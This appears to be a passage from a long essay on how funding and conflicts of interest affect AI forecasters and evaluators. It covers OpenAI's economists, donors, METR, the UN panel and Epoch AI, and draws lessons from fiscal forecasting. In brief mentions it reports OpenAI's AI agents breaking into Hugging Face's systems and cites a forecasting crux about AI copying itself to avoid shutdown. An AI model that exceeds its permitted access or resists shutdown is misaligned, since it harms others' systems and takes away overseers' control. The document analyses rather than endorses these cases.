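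In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish unfavorable findings about AI's economic effects. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, the economist Tom Cunningham had left in September, frustrated by limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two people quit over the dispute, and cites data on jobs that AI might replace as an example of the unfavorable findings.

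Several outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on WIRED's reporting, so their coverage adds no evidence. Landymore notes in *Closed Book* that the account of the departures came from four unnamed sources. Cunningham's message is stronger evidence than an anonymous complaint because he worked on the team and put his name to it. Still, it is one employee's view of the team's direction and doesn't show that a particular result was wrong or that managers altered one.

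The suspected harm is selective publication. Suppose the economists complete ten studies, five of which find that AI is destroying jobs. If the company publishes all five reassuring studies but only two of the alarming ones, 71% of its published studies will be reassuring, compared with half of those completed.

OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). This may well be true, but it doesn't contradict the accusation, because a team can take on more subjects and also become more cautious about bad news.

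OpenAI had already reorganised the team once. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was disbanding its AGI Readiness group, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for advanced AI, and moving the group's economists to another part of the company. Moving economists out of a group that studied risk could change which questions they asked, though companies reorganise for many other reasons.

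OpenAI's economists continued to study jobs after the dispute. In April 2026, the company's forum posted *Understanding the Labor Market Through Real-World Usage Data*, a recorded talk featuring Alex Martin Richmond, a labour economist on the team. But outsiders can't tell from the talk whether the company is withholding other results, and they can't easily repeat research that depends on records of how people use a company's products.

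AI companies' interests also don't reliably push their forecasts in one direction. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) compared what the two companies told the public in a single week in May. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said there was a real possibility that AI would displace human labour on a very large scale. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a jobs apocalypse was unlikely and that he had been wrong to expect AI to wipe out whole categories of jobs. The two companies sell similar products, so wanting to sell AI can't by itself explain why their forecasts differed.

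Neither statement was specific enough to score as a forecast. A "real possibility" could mean 5% or 50%, and Olah gave no date or number of jobs. Altman may have changed his mind because of the evidence or because the new view suits his company better, and his announcement would look the same either way.

### Donors with money in AI companies

In 2026, critics turned from AI companies to the donors who fund outside scrutiny of those companies. Their main targets were evaluators, who test AI systems or check whether a company is following its safety rules. Forecasters received much less of this criticism, though they often share donors with evaluators.

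Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The forum had published a letter on how evaluators should work inside AI companies, much as resident inspectors work inside nuclear plants, and had said they should be meaningfully independent. Bak-Coleman doubts that many of the forum's own members qualify. In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had names like "Cleaner Futures".

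Bak-Coleman's claim about investment is partly a matter of public record. Jaan Tallinn, one of Epoch AI's donors, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, also took part. However, these investments don't establish what either man owns now, and Bak-Coleman doesn't say how large any shareholding is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in late October that Anthropic had applied to list its shares. The application may settle part of the question, because US rules require such documents to name anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares. A donor with 1% might not appear, even though 1% of a company this large would be worth a fortune.

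Most of the other ties that critics describe concern grants, jobs and friendships, not shares.

| Organisation | Its role | Ties that critics or the organisation itself have described |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Evaluator | Some staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared centre that also hosts AI company staff |
| Guidelight | Evaluator | Its chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics |
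| Redwood Research | Investigator of AI incidents | Coefficient Giving funds it |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Reviewer of evidence | Members include employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Forecaster | Its grants come from the same circle of donors, and one of its co-founders now runs Guidelight |

Bak-Coleman thinks the public has to trust the whole arrangement, not just the people in it. He expects defenders to say that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees of AI companies have sold theirs, but he doesn't think this addresses the problem. The test he uses, taken from METR's own policy, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust an assessment materially less.

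The reply about charitable vehicles deserves more weight than he gives it, but it is incomplete. Suppose a charity owns $500 million of shares in an AI company and pays an evaluator $5 million to test the company's models. If a damning report lowers the share price by 2%, the charity loses $10 million, twice the size of the grant. Nobody at the charity becomes poorer, so nobody there has a personal financial motive for wanting a favorable report. But the charity has $10 million less for its other work, which its staff may care about a great deal.

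Many of these donors also believe that AI is dangerous and want officials to take the danger seriously. A frightening report would lower the value of their shares but help their cause, so nobody can predict the direction of any bias from the shares alone. Bak-Coleman's comparison with oil companies is therefore less exact, because oil companies that fund research seldom want it to show that oil is more harmful than people think.

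#### The evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and named METR as an example. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. He also points to METR's disclosure of its staff's social ties. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to step aside, and he thinks METR's staff would fail the same test.

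Gyges praised METR for its candour. The disclosure does count in its favour, but disclosing a friendship doesn't weaken it. Gyges hasn't shown, however, that METR softened a finding about Anthropic. His point about authority is stronger than his point about friendship, because an evaluator with no friends at a company can still lose its access by annoying the company.

Counting people's former employers can also mislead. Cunningham left OpenAI because he was unhappy with it, and he now works at METR. A diagram of staff movements would show this as a link between the two organizations, but he may be harder on OpenAI than someone who never worked there.

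A charitable grant paid for Redwood Research to provide scrutiny that an AI company wanted. OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other organisation after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. Relying on a foundation's money is arguably better for Redwood than relying on OpenAI's fees, but Stan worries about where foundations will get their money in future.

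#### The UN's panel

The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report in mid-2026. The panel draws on the work of evaluators and forecasters, though it is neither itself. The report named the panel's funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the report gave no amounts or conditions for this funding and no declarations of the members' own interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture.

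The jobs of the UN AI panel's members are public. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* reported that the members include a senior research director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio, one of the two chairs, as co-president of the research organisation LawZero. Readers can learn from a job title who pays a member's salary, but not what shares she owns or who funds her laboratory. Other scientific bodies ask their experts to disclose more. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel has a committee review its experts' declarations in confidence.

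This is partly because governments couldn't agree on detailed rules when they created the AI panel. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, notes that the panel's founding document left out how it would set its procedures. In the UN's climate panel, a body of all member states decides the rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

Tucker and colleagues also objected that the report relied on evidence from AI developers and people close to them, even though it warned readers about developers who assess themselves. They cited, for example, a forecast of how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is growing. They thought the report's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some prominent panel members, and they wanted to know how the panel had chosen its priorities. The critics and their publisher declared connections of their own. Virginia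 Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the magazine that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

The accusation became more specific in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after Ahmed's investigation for Byline Times. An acknowledged conflict is more serious than a missing form. But a tie to a donor is not the same as owning shares, and the acknowledgement doesn't establish that the ties changed anything in the report.

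#### The forecasters

Bak-Coleman mentions only one forecaster, the Forecasting Research Institute, and only in passing. He includes it because Guidelight's chief executive, Page Hedley, helped found it, and because donors linked to effective altruism have funded it. Neither fact shows that the institute or its staff own shares in an AI company. Bias is also somewhat easier to catch in forecasters than in evaluators, because anyone can check a forecast for 2027 at the end of 2027, while an evaluator's private judgment that a model is safe enough to release may never be tested so clearly.

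Money from AI shares could still affect forecasters, and there may soon be much more of it. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan points out that this projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their plans to list their shares. Some of the money will come from the companies themselves. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised a 5% stake to a fund that may focus partly on the labour market.

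A fund like that could pay for the employment forecasts that markets fail to supply. But suppose an institute gets most of its money from a fund whose assets are shares in one AI company. If the institute forecasts that AI will disappoint customers or that governments will severely restrict it, it is also forecasting a cut in its own budget. A single report would hardly move the share price, so the institute would have little to gain from skewing its forecast. The greater danger is that people whose income depends on AI's success come to find that success more plausible.

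### Three different kinds of complaint

FrontierMath is the only proven case of non-disclosure. Epoch AI admitted that it had failed to tell contributors who was paying and who would see their work, and its contract shows that the omission of OpenAI's name was deliberate. The evidence also shows that OpenAI's access created a conflict of interest, but not that it inflated the benchmark's scores.

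The disputes over OpenAI's economists and over donors with AI wealth also involve conflicts of interest, but no bias has been shown in either. The evidence is stronger in the OpenAI case, because an economist who worked there complained about the company's influence on research, whereas most critics of the donors infer influence from grants and careers. The OpenAI case would become more serious if a suppressed draft were found, and the donors' case would if an evaluator's report had become milder after a funder read it. The UN panel's disclosure is incomplete, but the panel did name its funders, which Epoch at first did not.

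The dispute over Mechanize is mainly about aims. Epoch's donors wanted to understand AI's progress so that the world could prepare for it. Three of the people they had helped support decided that the best response was to speed it up. Full disclosure would have spared some donors a surprise, but the two sides would still have disagreed about whether automating the economy is a good idea.

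## Conditions under which funded forecasts deserve trust

None of these disputes proved that a funder had changed a forecast, but readers have to decide how far to trust one long before anyone could prove it. Safeguards can help them decide. Each protects against only some of the ways funding can distort a forecast, so it matters which ones an organisation has.

### A promise to follow the evidence

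A truth-seeking mandate is a public, binding commitment to report what the evidence shows, whoever it helps. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* contains something close to one. Epoch promises to "study facts without an agenda", publish all its research by default and be open about how it reached its conclusions.

A mandate mostly helps against the gradual pressure on staff who hope for another grant. If a manager wants a gloomy report toned down, an employee or a critic can point to the organisation's promise. But an organisation that meant to slant its forecasts would readily make the same promise, so outsiders learn little about whether an organisation will keep it until an honest result upsets a funder.

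A mandate is also hardly binding unless someone can enforce it. Epoch's published commitments don't mention an outside body with that power. An organisation could go further by giving a few outsiders the right to investigate complaints and publish what they find.

### Hidden, declared and neutral aims

A forecaster can keep such a promise and still have an agenda. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, is open about its own. Vollmer's appeal for the project began with the claim that general AI might arrive within a few years and that society wasn't ready. It offered forecasts, policy recommendations, and exercises for officials and AI companies. The team also planned a scenario ending in which the US government responds wisely, and a playbook for what the government should do once such AI exists.

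A team that publishes a playbook for general AI has a reason to forecast early dates, because the playbook is worth more if general AI is close. Readers can allow for this incentive only if they can see it. If a company that sold AI security secretly paid an "impartial" institute to write the same scenario, few readers would think to question the dates.

Epoch AI tries to be neutral instead. It doesn't lobby or recommend policies, although its staff may give personal opinions. It will describe what a policy would do. For example, some proposed rules would cover only developers who use more than a set amount of computing power. Epoch might estimate how many developers such a rule would affect and point out that keeping the number small would mean raising the threshold, without saying whether to raise it.

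Even this example isn't entirely neutral, because the number of developers matters most to people who worry about the burden of regulation. People who worry about accidents would rather know how many the rule would prevent. Epoch could fairly reply that it can count developers but not prevented accidents. But if researchers publish only what they can count, the debate will tend to focus on those things.

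Epoch's mission also depends on a value judgment. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, writes that people will make better decisions on average if everyone knows more about AI. Someone who fears that good data will start a race to build AI would reject this, and wouldn't see Epoch's willingness to take on work that may speed up AI as neutral. Epoch would therefore have to defend its neutrality as it would any other position.

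Neutrality still has value. A forecaster can have opinions, but readers need the number to be the same whoever it helps, and a policy against recommendations removes one reason for changing it. An organisation that has spent a year campaigning for a law will be embarrassed if its next forecast makes the law look unnecessary, whereas Epoch has no such campaign to defend.

The drawback of Epoch's policy is that an organisation that knows a great deal about AI won't officially tell governments what to do with that knowledge, so the advice may come from people who know less. The AI Futures Project doesn't have this problem. Its approach suits a scenario, which readers can treat as an argument, better than it would suit a database that people on all sides have to share.

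### Naming the funder and the terms

Virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah point out in *The Limits of Transparency*. But disclosure only tells readers where to look for influence, and doesn't block any form of it.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. According to *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people generally don't discount a biased adviser's advice as much as they should, even when they know about the conflict. Advisers may also exaggerate more after disclosing it, because they feel they have given fair warning and expect listeners to discount what they say. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined these two motives experimentally and found that each can lead to more biased advice.

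An invented example shows how disclosing a funder could leave a reader worse off. An adviser thinks a disaster has a 10% chance but wants officials to worry. If nobody knows who pays her, she says 13%, and the official believes her. If she has to name her funder, the official will subtract three points from whatever she says. She expects this and says 18%, so the official ends up at 15%, which is further from her real estimate than 13% was.

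Not every experiment has produced this result. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that some studies suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm. But they argue that disclosure tends to succeed in the laboratory when the experimenters make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Bias in forecasting is seldom that obvious. Feedback on a forecast about 2040 also takes years to arrive, and until then it can't help keep a disclosed conflict in check.

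These experiments are a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, but they don't justify secrecy. The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems needed to know who was paying in order to decide whether to take part. Disclosure also has few drawbacks, except when a client has a legitimate secret, such as a government's unannounced law.

The terms of a funding contract are often more useful to readers than the funder's name. Readers who know only that OpenAI paid for a study have to guess how much that influenced the researchers, but from the contract they can learn whether the company could delay publication or see the data first.

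### The last word on the number

Editorial independence means that forecasters can publish their results without the funder's approval, so the funder can't rewrite or suppress a report. The best evidence on this independence comes from government budgets, because a government both pays for the official forecast and gains from an optimistic one. When the forecast shows plenty of revenue, the government can put off raising taxes or cutting spending.

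Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts from 33 countries with what happened. On average, they were too optimistic by these amounts:

| Years ahead | Budget balance (% of GDP) | Economic growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Larger errors are normal at longer range, but honest forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. Here the bias also grew with range. Frankel attributes this to greater uncertainty, which leaves more room for wishful thinking. If he is right, forecasts of AI in 2040 may be especially prone to bias. The errors also affected policy. In 2001 the White House predicted budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, which helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes. The ten-year outlook soon swung to a deficit of $5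 trillion.

A strict limit on budget deficits didn't make governments' forecasts more honest. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel found that governments met such targets by adjusting their forecasts instead of their policies, especially in booms. For every 1% by which output exceeded its trend, euro members' two-year budget forecasts were too optimistic by about another 0.5% of GDP. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, most euro countries that broke the limit predicted every year until the crisis of 2010 that they would soon be back under it. An AI company that promises to pause if it forecasts a danger above some threshold would face the same temptation to adjust its forecasts.

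#### What happened in Chile

In 2000, Chile introduced a system that takes the key judgments away from officials. One panel of experts estimates how far the economy is above or below its trend, and another estimates the long-run price of copper, the country's main export. The government has to save extra revenue when output and copper prices are high. Frankel credits this system with keeping Chile's forecasts free of the usual optimism. Its one-year-ahead forecasts of the budget balance were too pessimistic by an average of 1.4% of GDP.

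That average is weaker evidence for the panels than it looks, because 23 of the 33 years it covers, 1977 to 2009, came before the new system. Chile's more convincing achievement was saving most of its windfall when copper prices rose between 2003 and 2008, which let it spend freely in the 2009 recession.

The system has worked less well since then. The structural deficit (the deficit after allowing for the business cycle and copper prices) was 3.2% of GDP in 2024, against a target of 1.9%, according to the Consejo Fiscal Autónomo's *Informe sobre desviaciones de las metas de Balance Estructural* (2025). Revenue was $4.3 billion below the budget forecast. In 2025 the structural deficit reached 3.7%, and Torres (2026), an academic at a Chilean policy centre, writes that revenue has been systematically overestimated in recent years.

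The government's budget office, not the panels, forecast all that revenue, and it expected too much from ordinary taxpayers, from lithium and from a new law against tax evasion. The part of that law that encouraged people to bring capital home raised only 15.6% of the predicted sum. The errors may not have been political, since the price of lithium fell and few people can foresee that. But protecting two of the numbers in a forecast doesn't protect the others. Chile's independent fiscal council had warned since early 2024 that the government might miss its target, and the government still didn't cut spending enough.

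#### Independent forecasters elsewhere

Independent bodies have improved official budget forecasts in some countries. *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) found that among countries in breach of the 3% deficit limit, forecasts were less over-optimistic if an independent national institution produced them. *Good intentions without commitment*, a VoxEU summary of a newer analysis of 27 EU countries from 1998 to 2020, reports an average error close to zero, but countries differed widely. Italy, Belgium and Portugal were among those that were persistently too optimistic, while others were too pessimistic. Independent institutions seemed to make budget plans more accurate if they appeared often in the media.

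The same researchers would rather have an independent institution write the economic forecast than approve the government's. An institution that can only approve or refuse will refuse only in extreme cases, which leaves the government free to be somewhat too optimistic every year. An AI forecaster who only endorses a funder's estimate would be in the same weak position.

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, call their findings of more accurate forecasts tentative because many councils are young and they differ from country to country. Governments that set up a council may also have been more careful to begin with. Researchers now have more councils to study. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Council Dataset*, counted 54 in operation at the end of 2024. The European Commission considers such bodies useful if they have a strong legal set-up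 and enough resources.

A funder who can't change a forecast's results may still control its assumptions. US politicians have set expiry dates on tax cuts that they openly intended to extend. The Congressional Budget Office has to forecast the law as written, so it had to assume the cuts would expire, which limited the revenue loss it reported. An AI company could similarly commission an otherwise independent forecast of accidents that has to assume all developers follow their own safety rules. Editorial independence should therefore include the right to reject an assumption, or at least to publish a second forecast without it.

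Funders who give forecasters independence may have to pay for a report they think is wrong. A reasonable compromise is to let funders comment on a draft and publish their comments if they wish, but not give them a veto.

### More than one funder

An organisation with several funders has less reason to fear losing any one of them. Suppose an organisation depends on a single $20 million grant, and publishing an unwelcome report would cut the chance of renewal by five percentage points. Publishing would then cost it $1 million in expected income. If it instead had ten grants of $2 million each, and the report cut the chance of renewal by the same amount for only one of them, the expected loss would be $100,000.

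This works only if the funders want different things. Ten foundations that all fear AI would dislike the same report, so the expected cost would again be $1 million. An AI company, a trade union and a foundation worried about catastrophe would be a better mix, although each would still like some results and not others.

More funders also mean more applications, more reports and more people who expect the organisation to study their favourite subject. Longer grants are another way to reduce the pressure, since a forecaster with a five-year grant has to worry about renewal once instead of five times. There is little direct evidence that either arrangement produces better forecasts, so the case for them rests mainly on incentives.

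### Decisions made before the answers arrive

Announcing the questions, the formula for combining the answers and the publication date in advance stops an organiser from choosing them later to suit a result. It also stops the organiser from running five panels and publishing only the highest forecast, provided all five panels are announced beforehand.

Chile shows how much difference later changes can make. From the creation of its budget rule in 2001 through 2023, its governments missed their original targets in 13 of 23 years. They often revised a target when they expected trouble meeting it, and they missed the revised targets in only eight years. Their success rate was 43% against the original targets and 65% against the revised ones. The country's fiscal council wants governments to stop revising targets in this way except in emergencies.

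AI forecasters need freedom to change their questions, because a benchmark can become useless within a year. They can keep the old question on record, add the new one, and explain the change before they see any new answers. This takes some staff time and makes reports longer. It also doesn't prevent slanted questions, because a funder can announce a slanted set in advance as easily as a fair one.

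### Bringing in the opponents

It is harder to slant the questions or choose a one-sided panel when people who disagree with the funder help design the study, an arrangement researchers call an adversarial collaboration. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, with money from Open Philanthropy. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes how 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were specialists suggested by Open Philanthropy's staff and others in effective altruism.

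| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI surpasses people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI has severe negative effects within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

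The institute would have reported a 20% chance of catastrophe if it had surveyed only the people its funder helped to find, and 0.12% if it had surveyed only the sceptics. Because it included both groups, readers can see that the result depends almost entirely on who is asked.

The collaboration also shows how much a question's time limit matters. A funder would find the two groups far apart if it asked only about 2100, but fairly close if it asked about the next thousand years. The thousand-year question also covered a wider range of harms, including very low well-being. Both groups expected very capable AI, but they disagreed about how quickly it would become dangerous and whether society would respond well enough.

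Hardly anyone changed their mind much. The groups looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their views. One of the best was whether the evaluator METR, or a group like it, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that resolving one of the top cruxes would, on average, close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The larger 2022 tournament ended the same way. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither specialists nor superforecasters persuaded the other side much in four months of discussion, although they had incentives to share their best arguments.

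A funder should pay for an adversarial collaboration because it lets each side object to a loaded question or a missing argument before publication, not in the hope of getting one agreed number. The institute judged that the two groups could summarise each other's case well. One reader disagreed, and noted that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

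People who have finished adversarial collaborations in other fields mostly recommend them. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. Most thought the work was better than their usual research, none thought it was worse, and 27 would do it again. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, but nobody thought the results had favoured the other side more than their own. The survey included only people whose projects had been published or were close to publication, so it probably makes the method look easier and more pleasant than it is.

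The main drawback is the time required. In the AI collaboration, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. If everyone had matched their group's median, the total would have been about 1,200 hours, enough for some 1,700 responses to a LEAP survey. A funder might also pick weak opponents. The scholars in the survey advised bringing in a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so she couldn't favour anyone.

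### Keeping score in public

Public scoring gives forecasters a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on the funder. If an organisation's forecasts keep missing in the direction that suits its donors, anyone can see the pattern, at least in its near-term forecasts.

However, the scores may not show whom to believe about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so these results give no reason to prefer either group's view of AI's long-term dangers.

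Organisations can learn more from a public explanation of their errors than from a score alone. Chile's Autonomous Fiscal Council (2024) asked the budget office to publish a yearly analysis of the size and causes of its forecast errors for each source of revenue. AI forecasters could do this cheaply. If the analysis showed that a panel had underestimated programming scores but not company revenue, readers would know which of its forecasts to adjust.

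*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), a paper on large public projects, recommends independent audits of forecasts and stronger incentives for accuracy. It cites suggestions to fire forecasters whose errors are very large and have severe consequences, and to sue forecasters for gross neglect or deliberate manipulation. In AI, firing people for a single bad miss would be a mistake, because even good forecasters sometimes miss badly, and those who feared for their jobs would stick to vague predictions. It makes more sense to punish forecasters for hiding results or for erring in the same direction year after year.

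### Whether a funder with a cause can pay for honest forecasts

People who care a lot about AI's future are the most likely to fund forecasts of it, so readers who dismissed every forecast with such a funder would have few left.

There is a good argument that these funders want the truth. A foundation that fears AI has to decide how much to spend on preventing accidents, engineered viruses or cyberattacks, and a false forecast would lead it to waste money. Coefficient Giving hoped to use better forecasts in its grantmaking. As Open Philanthropy, it also paid for the adversarial collaboration. A cynical funder would have been unlikely to do that, since the resulting report gave full space to people who thought the main danger was about 170 times less likely than the worried group did.

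A funder can want accurate answers to small questions and still be unwilling to doubt the large assumption its work depends on. A foundation with 50 staff working on AI risk could accept that cyberattacks are less likely than it thought and viruses more likely. But if a forecast implied that AI risk as a whole was negligible, those 50 people would need other work. Even if they were all honest, they could read that forecast with more hostility than the others.

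Funders may also value a forecast for its effects. Neel Nanda, a donor to the AI Futures Project, wrote that the timeline in *AI 2027* was substantially faster than he would predict, but he gave $5,000 because he thought the scenario had clarified his own thinking and would get the public's attention. Those are good reasons to donate, but donations made for those reasons don't reward forecasters for getting the dates right.

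A funder with a cause can finance honest forecasts, and probably does so most reliably when it is their main user. A foundation that relies on a forecast to spend its own $100 million pays for any error. If it uses the forecast to persuade a government to spend $10 billion, exaggeration costs it almost nothing and may help its cause. The more a forecast is meant for other people, the more it needs opponents of the funder's cause on the panel and a publication plan that the funder can't change.

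### Epoch AI against the list

Epoch AI does well on some of these safeguards and badly on one.

| Safeguard | What Epoch AI does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-seeking mandate | Publicly promises impartiality and makes no policy recommendations | An outside body to enforce the promise |
| Disclosure | Lists donations of $70,000 or more, and its main clients | The value and terms of client contracts |
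| Editorial independence | Asks whether it will have full control of publishable results before it accepts work | Publication of some private work, such as advice to governments |
| Several funders | Names nine donors | A second large donor |
| Plans fixed in advance | Promises to name the funders when it releases a benchmark | A general commitment to announce questions and publication plans |
| Opponents | Employs people with differing beliefs about AI | A formal role for outside critics |
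| Public scoring | Helped to score a survey of forecasts for 2025 | A regular review of its own long-range forecasts |

It depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which accounts for about 96% of its donations with stated amounts. That share rose from 86% for donations dated 2025 to 98% for those dated 2026. Other donors would have to give another $45.6 million to match what Coefficient Giving has given so far.

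These figures leave out some income, including client fees and a grant of unstated size from Schmidt Sciences, but the omitted income would have to total nearly $10 million to bring Coefficient Giving's share down to 80%. Client fees would also create a different kind of dependence, since some clients are AI companies. Epoch keeps part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares so that it will have more money if AI becomes more important. It discloses these holdings, but they give it a small stake in the success of the industry it studies.

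Some evidence suggests that the promise of independence is real. Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch after Sevilla had voiced his doubts about AI's dangers and four of Epoch's staff had left to create Mechanize. A donor who demanded agreement would probably have stopped funding Epoch by then.

However, a funder can more easily tolerate a director's opinions than a finding that undermines its whole strategy, and outsiders can't tell whether Epoch has ever had such a finding. A friendly donor can also change its plans abruptly, as Coefficient Giving did when it closed its Forecasting Fund. The latest grant is 2.7 times the size of the April 2025 grant, so it may give Epoch a few years to find other donors.

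The promise offers more assurance about Epoch's data than about its choice of subjects. A rival who doubts its count of data centres can make another, and an error that favoured the donor would be embarrassing. But no outsider can check a study that nobody proposed. A reader can therefore rely on Epoch's figures for computing power with some confidence, and should look elsewhere to judge which questions about AI matter most.

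### A checklist for any funded forecast

Few forecasts will pass every test below. A forecast that fails several may still be right, but readers should look for supporting evidence from an organisation with different funders before acting on it.

1. **Funder:** Who paid, and would they gain from a higher or a lower number?
2. **User:** Will the funder act on the forecast itself, or does it want to persuade somebody else?
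3. **Control:** Could the funder choose the assumptions, delay the report or stop it from coming out?
4. **Dependence:** How much of the forecaster's income comes from its largest funder, and has it ever published something that this funder disliked?
5. **Timing:** Did the organiser announce the questions, the method and the publication date before seeing any answers?
6. **Opponents:** Did people who disagree with the funder help to write the questions, and does the report show their forecasts separately?
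7. **Record:** How accurate were the forecaster's earlier predictions on similar subjects, and did they look equally far ahead?

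## Making forecasting tools and data open to all

Most of the questions in that checklist are easier to answer if the forecaster publishes its working. Much of this working is forecasting infrastructure, meaning the shared software, question sets, resolution records, data and scoring code that people use to make and check forecasts. An organisation can publish some of this and keep the rest private, so a forecaster that calls itself open may still withhold the part a reader most needs.

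### What an outsider can check

| Layer | What outsiders can check if it is open | What they can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Platform code | Whether the site works as its owner claims | A complete forecasting website |
| Question texts | Topics, wording and deadlines | Questions for another panel |
| Individual forecasts | Whether a few unusual people drove the result | Data for testing new formulas |
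| Combining rule | Whether the published number follows from the forecasts | The formula |
| Resolution records | Whether the rules support each Yes or No | Answers for testing people and AI systems |
| Scoring code | Whether the rankings are correct | A ready-made scoring system |
| AI forecasters | Which model, instructions and sources produced a number | A cheap forecaster for new questions |

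Some layers of a forecasting platform are of little use without others. Besides its community prediction, Metaculus has produced the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushes the result towards 0% or 100%. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* describes its formula as proprietary. Suppose the weighted forecasts come to 70% and the formula squares the odds. Odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, and the site shows 84%. A reader who can download the forecasts but not the formula can't tell how much of the 84% came from the forecasters.

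Access to individual forecasts also lets outsiders try other formulas for the community prediction. The same analysis recalculated that prediction from only the best 5, 10 or up to 30 forecasters to test whether a small skilled group would do better than the crowd.

Outsiders need records of how questions resolved to check forecasts for bias. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed its 2022 tournament, 38 questions had resolved. If a platform gave 38 unrelated events a 20% chance each, the share that happened would have to differ from 20% by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 events, a difference of 2.5 points would be enough. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The analysis found that the forecasts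 generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### Metaculus' move to open source

In June 2024, Metaculus' chief executive announced that the platform would become open source, meaning that anyone could read, copy, change and reuse its code (Turan, 2024). Turan argued that tools made for the public need the trust of forecasters, who would be able to audit and criticise the code. He also wanted outsiders to contribute improvements, researchers to test their own formulas for combining forecasts on Metaculus' data, and non-profits to build internal forecasting sites from the code.

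Metaculus had considered this before and hesitated. Staff worried about security, how hard the code was to understand, and forecasters who might exploit the scoring. After a new scoring system had run for some time without trouble, Turan decided that the benefits outweighed these risks.

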